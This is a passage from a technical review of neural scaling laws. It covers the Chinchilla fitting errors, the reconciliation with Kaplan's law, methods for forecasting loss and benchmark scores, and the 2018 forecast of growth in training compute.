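| Best parameters at Gopher's compute | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best tokens at Gopher's compute | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

Besiroglu and colleagues put the original law's recommended ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter. The unrounded constants give that ratio at roughly ten times Gopher's compute. Their refit gives about 20, in line with Chinchilla's ratio and with the two methods that didn't use the formula. So the disagreement between the methods, which Hoffmann and colleagues attributed to curvature, came mostly from a bad fit.

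Two separate faults caused it. The first was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because the law raises the number of training tokens to this power, the rounding inflates the data term by 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The printed law therefore predicted losses that were too high, and its residuals did not centre on zero.

The second fault was in the search for the constants. Even with the unrounded values, the original law fitted the recovered runs worse than the refit did, and a likelihood ratio test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶. A lead author on the Chinchilla paper later explained that the team had averaged the Huber loss over runs instead of summing it. With over 400 runs, the average is hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so the improvement from each step became small enough to stop L-BFGS before it reached the best constants.

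The same mistake explains the narrow interval. In each of the 100 repeat fits, the search barely moved from its starting point, so the estimates barely differed. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted 4,000 resampled datasets to convergence and got a standard error of 0.018 for a. This makes the 80 percent interval about 50 times as wide as the original. They estimated that an interval as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 training runs.

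Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, largely ruled out the possibility that the wide interval came from imprecise readings of losses off a colour scale. They recovered 115 runs from a different figure in the Chinchilla paper, where height on the page gives the loss. Their interval for a was about 0.045 wide and centred near 0.50. They could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting every repeat fit from the values already fitted.

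### Checks that would have exposed the fault

Neither team ran a posterior predictive check. Hoffmann and colleagues had a single best fit with resampled intervals, not a posterior. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that most scaling-law fits stop at a point estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues used residual plots, likelihood ratio tests and resampling, all on the runs they had fitted. The published constants are still enough to work out which test statistics would have failed. The calculations below are not from either paper, and they use the refit in place of the recovered runs because its residuals cluster tightly around zero.

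Checking the mean residual would have revealed the rounding error. The likelihoods that Besiroglu and colleagues report imply that the refit's predictions are typically off by about 0.5 percent. With that much scatter, the average residual over 240 runs should nearly always be within 0.1 percent of zero. For a language model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the refit and the original fit with unrounded constants both predict a loss of 2.53. The printed constants give 2.58, which is 2 percent too high.

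A proper fit will almost always pass a check on the mean residual, as with the slope of a fitted line, because fitting adjusts E until the mean is close to zero. A large mean residual therefore points to a mistake in fitting or reporting rather than a wrong formula.

The effect of early stopping is harder to see because it changes two terms in ways that cancel within most of the data. Compared with the refit, the unrounded original has a floor E that is about 0.12 lower and a data term that is higher by about the same amount at 20 billion tokens. But the data term shrinks as tokens increase and the floor does not, so the original law predicts too low a loss for small language models trained on a great deal of text. At 10²¹ operations, it predicts a loss 0.036 lower than the refit for a language model with 500 million parameters, and 0.003 higher for one with 10 billion. The first gap is 1.5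 percent, three times the typical error.

A good test statistic for this fault is therefore the slope of the residuals against model size among runs with equal compute. Small language models would have had higher loss than the law predicted, and large ones about the predicted loss. This pattern also explains the bad advice, since a law that underestimates the loss of small language models trained on a lot of text will lead people to choose models that are too small.

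Checking interval coverage would have shown that the range for a was too narrow. The analyst simulates many datasets from the fitted law, refits each one with the same procedure, and counts how often the interval contains the value of a used in the simulation. If estimates of a scatter with a standard error of 0.018, an interval 0.001 wide contains the true value about 2 percent of the time, not the intended 80 percent. The unrounded original constants give a = 0.456, just outside the interval published with them. Checking coverage of individual losses would have been much less useful, because most of the uncertainty in a loss is run-to-run scatter, which would hide an error in the uncertainty about a.

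All of these checks would have led to the same revision, which was to keep the formula but run the search properly and report more digits.

### The conflict with Kaplan's law

The Chinchilla result contradicted an earlier scaling law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the language model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Their value of a was 0.73. If a is 0.5, the model and the amount of text both grow about 3.2-fold.

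For a training budget of 10²¹ operations, the optimal model size is 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion under Hoffmann and colleagues' lowest-loss method. Extrapolating to Gopher's compute with each method's exponent gives about 480 billion and 69 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two language models at the 10²¹ budget, one with 4.74 billion parameters and one with 2.80 billion, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

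Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and which developers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every run and treated losses from partway through as the final losses of shorter runs. Those losses were too high because the learning rate had not yet come down, so training on less text looked worse than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues added that most of Kaplan's models were small.

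Later work found other causes. One was that Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process, out of their model sizes. The omission matters far more for small models. Based on the layer sizes in the Chinchilla paper, embeddings make up about 39 percent of the parameters in its smallest language model and 1 percent in its largest.

Pearce and Song showed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) how much of the conflict this could explain. The number of embedding parameters grows roughly as the cube root of the number of non-embedding parameters. Embeddings dominate the total in very small language models, so the term A/N^α shrinks only as the number of non-embedding parameters to the power −α/3. The best number of non-embedding parameters then grows as compute to the power β/(α/3 + β), which is 0.72 with the unrounded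 Chinchilla exponents.

They also used the Chinchilla law to generate losses for 20 simulated language models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, about the range Kaplan had used. They analysed these losses as Kaplan had and got an exponent close to 0.73. This resembles a predictive check because it tests whether one law can reproduce another team's result, but it has no posterior or p-value.

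According to the summary in *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), Porian and colleagues (2024) traced the conflict to how researchers count compute, how long the learning rate takes to warm up at the start of training, and whether researchers tune the training settings separately for each model size. That list doesn't include the gradual lowering of the learning rate, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed. A long warmup takes up a larger share of a short run, so at small compute budgets it penalises language models that train on few tokens. The best model size then looks too small at those budgets and seems to grow too fast with compute.

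These faults all affect small runs differently from large ones. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested this by altering the parameter counts in the recovered Chinchilla data and refitting. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed A but barely changed α. Adding a constant to every count moved α from 0.20 to 0.48 as the constant went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million.

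More runs from Kaplan's recipe would not have revealed any of this, because they would have had the same schedule, warmup and way of counting. They would have fit the law and narrowed the interval around the wrong exponent. A holdout check with randomly chosen runs would have passed for the same reason. Much larger runs might have shown a bend, because embeddings and warmup matter less as language models grow, but finding its cause required changing the recipe, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they matched the schedule to the length of each run.

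*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) explicitly treats fitted constants as valid only for one network family, training-data mix and training recipe.

### Fits since 2025

Recent work mostly supports the figure of 20 tokens per parameter at the scales where Hoffmann and colleagues trained, but casts doubt on extrapolations far beyond them. Schaeffer and colleagues found differences of 3.6 to 15.2 percent between the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts and a standard calculation from its layer sizes. When they refitted the law with three versions of the counts, the best ratio stayed near 20 each time.

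The ratio of tokens to parameters is more sensitive to a few unusual runs. When Besiroglu and colleagues put back the five outliers they had excluded, β rose from 0.37 to 0.45, although they judged that their main conclusions still held. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a β of 0.46 from 217 of the recovered runs, all below 10²¹ operations. Its constants imply about 27 tokens per parameter at 10¹⁹ operations but only about 6 at Gopher's compute, where the refit in the table gives 18 from nearly the same data.

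Czech and colleagues focused on the parabola method, which many developers prefer because it avoids the difficult search. They applied the method to noiseless runs simulated from the published Chinchilla law, and it did not recover that law. Loss is not exactly a parabola in log model size, so the fitted minimum is slightly off. With a wide range of sizes, the method recommended 5 percent too few tokens at 10²⁴ operations. The error was larger on real runs that Meta had used to plan its Llama 3 language models, because many of the tested sizes were far from the best one. The method recommended about 60 percent more tokens than a direct fit to those runs, which would waste an estimated 6.5 percent of the compute for the largest Llama 3. After they filtered out the badly placed runs, the two methods nearly agreed.

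They also showed why direct fits stop early. In one simulated example, changing A or B hardly affected the quality of the fit, while changing α or β affected it a great deal. An optimiser can therefore find good exponents and stop before it has found the best A and B. For any given α and β, ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B exactly, so the optimiser only has to search over α and β, which is far easier.

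Similar failures still happen. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports 900 fits of Kaplan's version of the formula. In 183 of them, the search left two of the four constants almost exactly at their starting values. The paper also warns against using the same ratio of tokens to parameters in every run. If D is always 20N, the N and D terms both depend on N alone, and when α and β are similar, the data can't be used to determine how much each term contributes to the loss.

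Videau and colleagues, in *Skaling* (2026), proposed an alternative formula in which the parameter and data terms interact instead of being added. This barely changed the fit on the Chinchilla runs, but it cut extrapolation errors several-fold on some other sets of runs.

Even a thorough search with the original formula can leave the constants ambiguous. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted four sets of real runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, with the standard procedure. They then looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic laws differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of that range arose because searches had stopped short of the best fit. But in a simulated example, two laws within 1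 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. A check on the original runs can't distinguish laws that fit them equally well, so the developer has to train a larger model to do so.

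## Predicting the loss and benchmark scores of larger models

A developer can use a set of small training runs to forecast a larger model's loss and its score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks. Researchers have tested both kinds of forecast on models they left out of the fit. Loss forecasts have been much more reliable than score forecasts and are usually close to the actual value.

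### Loss forecasts tested on larger models

A good test of a loss forecast comes from particle physics. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers (the network design behind most language models) to classify jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of collisions. They fitted the Chinchilla formula, with jets in place of tokens, to 136 small runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. After fitting it, they trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute.

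| Parameters | Training compute | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

These errors are small, but so are the differences in loss between the models. The measured loss fell by only 3.5 percent from the smallest model to the largest. The law predicted a fall of 0.024 and the actual fall was 0.028, so the law underestimated the benefit of a larger model by about 13 percent.

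The extrapolation was also shorter than the factor of 113 suggests. All five models processed about 3 billion jets, three times as many as any fitted run. With the published constants, the data term is the same for all five and makes up 94 to 97 percent of each predicted loss. So the test mostly shows that the data term stayed accurate when the amount of data tripled, and the five results are far from independent confirmations.

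Uslu and colleagues could not determine the floor of the loss, because any value from 0 to about 0.2 fitted the small runs almost equally well. They used a value near zero. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why this did little harm. It compares two data terms, one with no floor and one with a floor of 0.2, that have the same value and slope at 60 million jets, in the middle of the fitted range. They differ by less than 1 percent at 3 billion jets, but by about 7 percent at 3 trillion.

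The law was compared with models trained later, so nobody could have tuned it to them. This was not a predictive check, because the team gave no predictive distribution for the five losses. Varying the data exponent across their 80 percent interval would move the predictions by roughly 1 percent either way, so a miss of 0.66 percent is unremarkable. The large runs also used a slightly different recipe, with batches 32 times bigger and about 2.8 passes through the data, while none of the runs used to fit the law finished a single pass. The reported loss comes from the training data, so in later passes it covers jets the model had already seen, which may have lowered it a little.

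Bryant and Liu tested several formulas on nine sets of runs, five of them from published studies of language models. They wanted a law that still works when data is scarce and developers train on it repeatedly. The Chinchilla formula has no way to represent overfitting, which happens when a large model memorises a small dataset and predicts new data worse. Their alternative is:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

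Here D counts unique examples and T counts every example processed, including repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the formula can't predict a higher loss. The last term of h represents overfitting, which increases with model size and decreases with the amount of unique data.

For each set, they held out roughly the tenth of runs with the most compute, then repeated the test holding out those with the most unique data. The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of these 18 tests. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, its typical error for the most expensive runs was 0.8 percent, against 2.3 percent for the Chinchilla formula. Random cross-validation on the same runs favored the Chinchilla formula instead, with an average error of 1.7 percent against 2.8 percent for the new formula.

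One of the new formula's two defeats came on small language models trained on simple children's stories. It fitted the full set of runs with a typical error of 7.6 percent, better than any rival. But when it had to predict the most expensive runs from the others, its error was 18.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for a rival formula.

These are cross-validation scores, not predictive checks, but Bryant and Liu did produce intervals. They argue that resampling the runs and refitting gives intervals that are too narrow, because it measures how much the curve moves but not the noise in a new run or the errors in the formula. Instead, they sort the runs by compute and do something close to leave-future-out cross-validation, starting with a fit to the 40 percent that used the least compute. They use the spread of all the errors to set the width of the interval for a new prediction. This works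 as long as the formula's errors at the next scale are about as large as they were at earlier ones.

### A posterior over curves

Lee and colleagues took a Bayesian approach. Their prior-data fitted network is a neural network that learns to extrapolate by practising on artificial curves.

They generated 1.6 million curves from a prior. Some fall smoothly, some fall with one to three breaks where the slope changes, and some fall, rise and fall again. The last pattern is called double descent, and it occurs in real training when performance temporarily worsens as models get larger. They cut each curve at some point, showed the network the part before the cut, and trained it to assign probabilities to the values after the cut. The training objective was the log score, which rewards giving high probability to the true values. Because this score is proper, the network scores best on average by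 outputting the posterior predictive distribution that the prior implies. After training, the network approximates this distribution for a new curve in a single step, without computing a posterior for the constants of a formula.

On 72 curves from image classification, the network's typical error was 2.8 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the best conventional fit. Its stated uncertainty was less reliable. The team compared each confidence level with the share of outcomes that fell within the matching interval, then averaged the squared gaps. The averages ranged from 0.05 on the image curves to 0.11 on a group of language curves, which correspond to typical gaps of about 23 and 34 percentage points. Most rival methods did worse. Because the gaps were squared, the averages don't show whether the intervals were too narrow or too wide.

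This measure is related to a holdout predictive check, but Lee and colleagues didn't compute p-values for particular test statistics. They adjusted the prior by hand until its curves resembled real ones from several fields, which may have improved the network's performance on its test curves.

The team's most important choice was to allow no breaks after the cut in any practice curve that was falling at that point. The network therefore learned that a falling curve carries on as before. The team reasoned that after an unseen break "almost anything could happen" and that allowing for one would make the predictions too vague. The network does predict that a rising curve will turn down again, but when the team cut a double-descent curve before its rise, the network failed to predict the rise at all.

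### Bends beyond the small runs

No method could have done much better from the same points. To see why, it helps to write down a law with a bend. In 2022, Caballero and colleagues proposed broken neural scaling laws, which join several power laws smoothly. With one break, the law is:

y = c + a x^(−b) × (1 + (x/e)^(1/s))^(−Δs)

The break is at x = e, s sets how gradual it is, and Δ is the change in the exponent. When x is far below e, the bracket is almost exactly 1, so the break has no visible effect. When x is far above e, the exponent is b + Δ instead of b.

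Suppose a developer's largest small run uses 1 unit of compute, and loss follows this law with c = 0, a = 3, b = 0.05, Δ = −0.05, s = 0.5 and a break at 100 units. The loss stops falling at the break. An unbroken power law predicts a loss of 1.89 at 10,000 units, but the true loss is 2.38. At 1 unit, the break changes the loss by only about 0.00025 percent. If runs scatter by half a percent, as they do around the refitted Chinchilla law, the developer would need about four million runs of that size to make the standard error of their average loss as small as this effect.

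No posterior predictive or holdout check on the small runs could therefore reveal the break. Fitting a broken law to these runs doesn't help either, because nothing in the data shows that a break is needed or determines e or Δ. A broken law can, however, describe a bend that the runs already cover, so that a slow start at small scale doesn't distort the slope at the end. It can also fit curves that rise.

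The drawback of this flexibility is that each break adds three constants. When Lee and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the number of breaks and trimming early data, the typical error on double-descent curves ranged from 3.8 to 9.9 percent. If the observed part of a curve ends on a rise, the broken law predicts that the rise will continue forever. In Bryant and Liu's tests, a law with two breaks had an error of 6.7 percent on the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, almost three times the error of the plain Chinchilla formula. They had combined model size and data into one input, as is usual, so the law couldn't separate their effects.

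A Bayesian forecaster could include possible future breaks in the prior. Someone who gives the break in the example a 10 percent chance will still give it a 10 percent chance after seeing the small runs, because those runs are equally likely with or without the break. A 95 percent interval for the loss at 10,000 units would then have to reach 2.38. This range reflects the uncertainty better, but its width depends on an assumption that the small runs can't test. Most published ranges leave out the possibility of a break. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) plots a forecast whose 90 percent band widens with distance from the small runs, but notes that the band is conditional on the power law holding.

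### From loss to benchmark scores

Few people care about loss for its own sake. To forecast a benchmark score, researchers usually take two steps, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) sets out. They first use a scaling law to predict loss from model size and data, often measuring the loss only on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. They then convert loss into a score U with an S-shaped logistic curve:

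U(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

In this formula, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, not the loss of an untrained model. If k is negative, the score rises from b to b + a as loss falls. On a multiple-choice test with four options, b is about 25 percent, which is the score expected from guessing.

Both steps introduce errors, and the second can magnify errors from the first. Suppose k = −10, L₀ = 2.30 and a = 70 percentage points. Near the midpoint, a 1 percent error in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by 4 points.

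A worse problem arises if every small model scores near chance. Suppose a second curve has an a of only 35 points and a midpoint of 2.37. For any loss above 2.6, it differs from the first curve by less than 0.2 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, random variation moves a score by about 1.4 points, so models with losses above 2.6 can't show which curve is right. But at a loss of 2.0, the first curve predicts a score of 92 percent and the second predicts 59 percent.

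A fitted S-curve failed this way in an experiment from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). The curve, a sigmoid, fitted a language model's accuracy well over its first 80,000 training steps. At 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute, it overshot the true accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

Other forecasts have worked. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, without using the loss. The fitted runs used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, and the held-out models used up to 6.7 times more. The average error was under 3 percentage points, and a broken scaling law was almost as accurate. But the fit left out every run that scored within 5 points of chance, so the method works once a model scores clearly above chance on a task and can't predict when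 that will happen.

The choice of score also affects how much larger models appear to improve. Uslu and colleagues found that models with lower loss did better on two jet-sorting tests, although they made no numerical forecast of those results. On one test, the accuracy of their five large models stayed between 94.30 and 94.34 percent. A stricter measure, the number of unwanted jets the model rejects for each one it lets through, rose from 616 for the smallest model to 651 for the largest.

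### Emergence and observational scaling laws

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models score near chance on it and larger ones suddenly do well. Part of the suddenness can come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, and the tokens are independent, its score goes from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 percent. The score seems to jump at the end even though the gain per token is steady. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), choosing metrics carefully removes some but not all of this irregularity.

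Having too few models can also make a steep curve look like a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addressed this by using 77 models from 21 families, all already released by other developers. Families turn compute into ability at different rates, so compute alone predicts performance poorly across them. The researchers instead compressed each model's scores on standard benchmarks into three numbers that captured about 97 percent of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from those numbers to the score on the target task.

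They fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and tested it on 30 trained with more. On two arithmetic tasks, many models in the fitting set already scored nearly perfectly, which would have made the test too easy, so they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute. They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Publishing the curves first is a good answer to Eddy's worry about inventing a test after seeing the data.

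The curves predicted the stronger models' scores well on four tasks that earlier researchers had labelled emergent, even when the models used to fit the curves scored only slightly above chance. The team also held out the top tenth of models on two benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and accurately predicted the held-out models' scores. That test was small, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 held out on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

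Ruan and colleagues measured squared errors on held-out models and did not run a posterior predictive check. Their method addresses an easier problem than the developer's, because it predicts a new model's score on one task from that model's scores on other benchmarks, which are available only after training. Forecasting the score before training would also require a law relating compute to the three numbers, and that law differs between model families.

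### How data and setup change the relation

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), the largest survey of failures, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related benchmark scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, scattered widely, showed no trend, changed direction or got worse as loss fell (inverse scaling). On some tasks with inverse scaling, scores start to rise again in larger models, so extrapolating the early decline predicts the wrong direction.

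Lourie and colleagues counted 39 percent of tasks as predictable, meaning that the score followed a straight line against loss after a simple transformation. They put tasks with sudden improvements among the failures because S-curves are hard to extrapolate. Ruan's team had some success on those tasks, so 39 percent is not an upper limit on what can be predicted.

They also found that the relation between loss and score depends on the text used to measure loss. They compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most sensible ending to a short passage. When loss was measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 scored much higher at any given loss, probably because RedPajama contains more code, which lowers loss on code without helping with everyday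 passages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

A scaling law can also fail because of the experiment's setup rather than the task. Two research groups ran ten of the same tasks with some of the same training text, and the trends looked different on three of them. Scores on Commonsense QA rose cleanly as loss fell in one study but changed direction in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues recommend that researchers plot their data and run regression diagnostics before trusting a law in their own setting. These checks are the criticism step of Box's loop.

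### A neural network as the forecaster

If no single formula suits every task, a forecaster can try to learn the shapes of accuracy curves from examples. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 language model training runs and 66 tasks. The network takes as input a model's accuracy over the first 20 percent of its training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts accuracy for the remaining 80 percent.

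Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The team gave the logistic curves and the broken scaling laws the true future loss, so their errors came entirely from the second of the usual two steps, converting loss to scores. Of the ten benchmarks with separately published results, broken laws were more accurate than logistic curves on four and less accurate on six. On model families with different training data and designs, the errors of both formulas were about four times as large as on familiar ones.

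The comparison also favours the network because it uses the early accuracy of the run it is forecasting, while the formulas apply a relation fitted to other runs. Most of the network's advantage came from that accuracy history. A version without any loss information achieved about 90 percent of the improvement over logistic curves.

Unlike the formulas in this comparison, the network gives a range. Its 80 percent intervals contained 77.6 percent of the true accuracies on held-out data. This is good coverage, but it is an average over many tasks and runs, and the intervals could have done badly on some of them. The network predicts the rest of a run that has already begun, up to five times the compute observed so far, which is a narrower task than forecasting a larger model from small ones.

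### Why loss is easier to forecast than scores

Loss has several advantages over benchmark scores even when the training recipe stays the same. It is averaged over an enormous number of tokens, and it falls slightly whenever the model predicts one of them slightly better. A benchmark score usually counts answers as right or wrong over a few hundred or a few thousand questions, so it is noisier and doesn't change when a wrong answer gets closer to the correct one.

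The small runs also contain more information about loss than about benchmark scores. Small language models already predict text far better than chance and improve steadily with scale, so their losses help the developer estimate the slope that a larger model will follow. On a hard benchmark, the same small models may still be guessing, in which case the part of the curve that the developer wants to predict lies entirely beyond the data, like the break at 100 units.

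Finally, training directly reduces loss, which researchers usually measure on text similar to the training text. Whether a lower loss helps with a particular task depends on what the model learned that lowered it. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models trained on the same data to equal loss had similar abilities, even when their size, design and training settings differed. If the data changes, the old relation between loss and scores may no longer apply.

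With a fixed training recipe, researchers have forecast loss well over most of the ranges they have tested, but they have not been able to forecast benchmark scores reliably. Lourie and colleagues found no predictable relation between loss and benchmark score for most tasks, even when the training text and the text used to measure loss stayed the same.

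## The 2018 forecast of training compute

A scaling law can predict the loss from a given amount of compute, but forecasting when a developer will use that much compute requires a trend. The best-known early trend comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the training compute of 15 AI systems. The systems range from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, board-game programs that DeepMind announced in late 2017.

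OpenAI chose fairly well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. Where it could, it counted the operations in training. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming they ran at a third of full speed. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold over the period, and the best-fitting line showed it doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year.

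OpenAI gave no range around the 3.4-month doubling time and ran no predictive check. It warned that past trends couldn't show how long this one would last and that cost would eventually limit it, but thought it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) reports a bolder forecast from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who told a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years on proven hardware.

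### The forecast against the record

Carey puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. The table shows that figure doubled every 3.4 months, next to the largest run that Epoch AI lists for each year.

| Largest recorded run | Recorded operations | Implied by the trend | Trend too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 310 times |
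| Minerva, June 2022 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 5,800 times |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10³¹ | 52,000 times |

AlphaGo Zero's training compute was about 12 times the trend line's value. Starting the forecast from the line would have reduced the error by the same factor, but the forecast for 2025 would still have been off by a factor of more than 4,000. Errors in the compute estimates can't explain a gap that large, since Epoch AI treats even its most speculative figures as accurate to within a factor of about 30.

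Most of the shortfall against the forecast arose between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, when record training compute didn't quite double in 31 months. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, pointed out that the trend had predicted about ten doublings in three years and that there had been less than one. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record doubled about every 5.8 months, which was still too slow to keep pace with the forecast.

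### Eras and re-estimates

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) divides the history of training compute into three eras, based on 123 milestone systems published since 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. It then began doubling about every six months as deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, spread. From late 2015, a separate group of very large systems appeared, starting with AlphaGo. These systems used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others, and their compute doubled about every ten months (95 percent interval 7.7 to 17.1 months).

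The third era is the least well supported. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large systems by eye, then looked for a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They disclosed this and tried other thresholds, which moved the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. But a stable growth rate within the group doesn't show that the group is a separate population. They also suggested that a single trend might have slowed slightly after 2017, but preferred two trends partly because a few companies had sharply increased their funding. They computed their intervals by refitting the line to resampled and slightly perturbed data, and ran no posterior predictive check.

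Epoch AI returned to the question in May 2024 with three times as many estimates and a simpler definition of frontier systems, as those in the top ten by compute when they came out. Their compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, but formal tests for a change of slope strongly favoured a slowdown around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year. Cross-validation gave weaker support. With the two largest AlphaGo systems left out, allowing for the slowdown reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51.

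Epoch AI also tried something closer to a holdout check. Using only data from before GPT-3, it found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year among notable systems and 6.9-fold a year at the frontier. Starting from GPT-3, growth of three- to sevenfold a year implies between 7 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵, is well within that range. This is a comparison with later data rather than a predictive check, and a tenfold range is more likely to contain the result than a single trend line is to match it. Still, two more years of data would have helped a forecaster a great deal.

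The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), is that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval is four- to sixfold a year.

### What the 2018 data could have shown

A forecaster in 2018 could have tested how much the 3.4-month figure depended on particular systems. OpenAI published calculations for 11 of the 15 systems it analyzed, and Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero brings the total to 12. The estimates below are new calculations from those 12 figures and the systems' publication dates. They give a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to OpenAI's result.

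| Systems included | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 3.3 |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 3.7 |
| Without DQN, an Atari-playing system | 3.6 |
| Only those from 2013 onwards | 2.4 |
| Only those from before 2016 | 5.7 |

No single point accounts for the gap. Dropping any one of the 12 points gives a doubling time between 2.9 and 3.7 months. Starting the series later makes growth look faster, so a check on the start date would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

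The end of the series matters much more. Training compute for the eight systems from before 2016 doubles every 5.7 months, close to the rate since 2020, but including the four newest systems shortens the doubling time to 3.3 months. A forecaster who noticed this in 2018 could reasonably have thought either that growth had sped up for good or that a few unusually expensive projects had come out close together. The data couldn't show which explanation was right, although OpenAI's own account of the period gave some reason for caution. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most results had used one to eight chips, so part of the rise may have come from researchers making fuller use of existing hardware.

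The selection rule also had little effect on the rate. Sevilla and colleagues chose their systems by different criteria, such as citations and historical importance. When they restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 systems. The 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months was wide enough to include the later doubling time.

Selection does affect comparisons between periods. In the same analysis, the trend line for all systems up to December 2017 ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the line for later systems begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹. The later sample probably contains a larger share of modest systems, since typical training runs surely didn't shrink 20-fold overnight. The doubling time is below five months in each period, but 5.7 months when a single line is fitted to both.

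AlphaGo Zero made growth look faster in 2018, when it was at the end of the trend line, but made later growth look slower in data running to 2022, where it was near the start of the newest era. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of record-setting systems since 2016 doubled about once a year with the two largest AlphaGo systems included, and much faster without them. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that the pair "single-handedly warp the trend".

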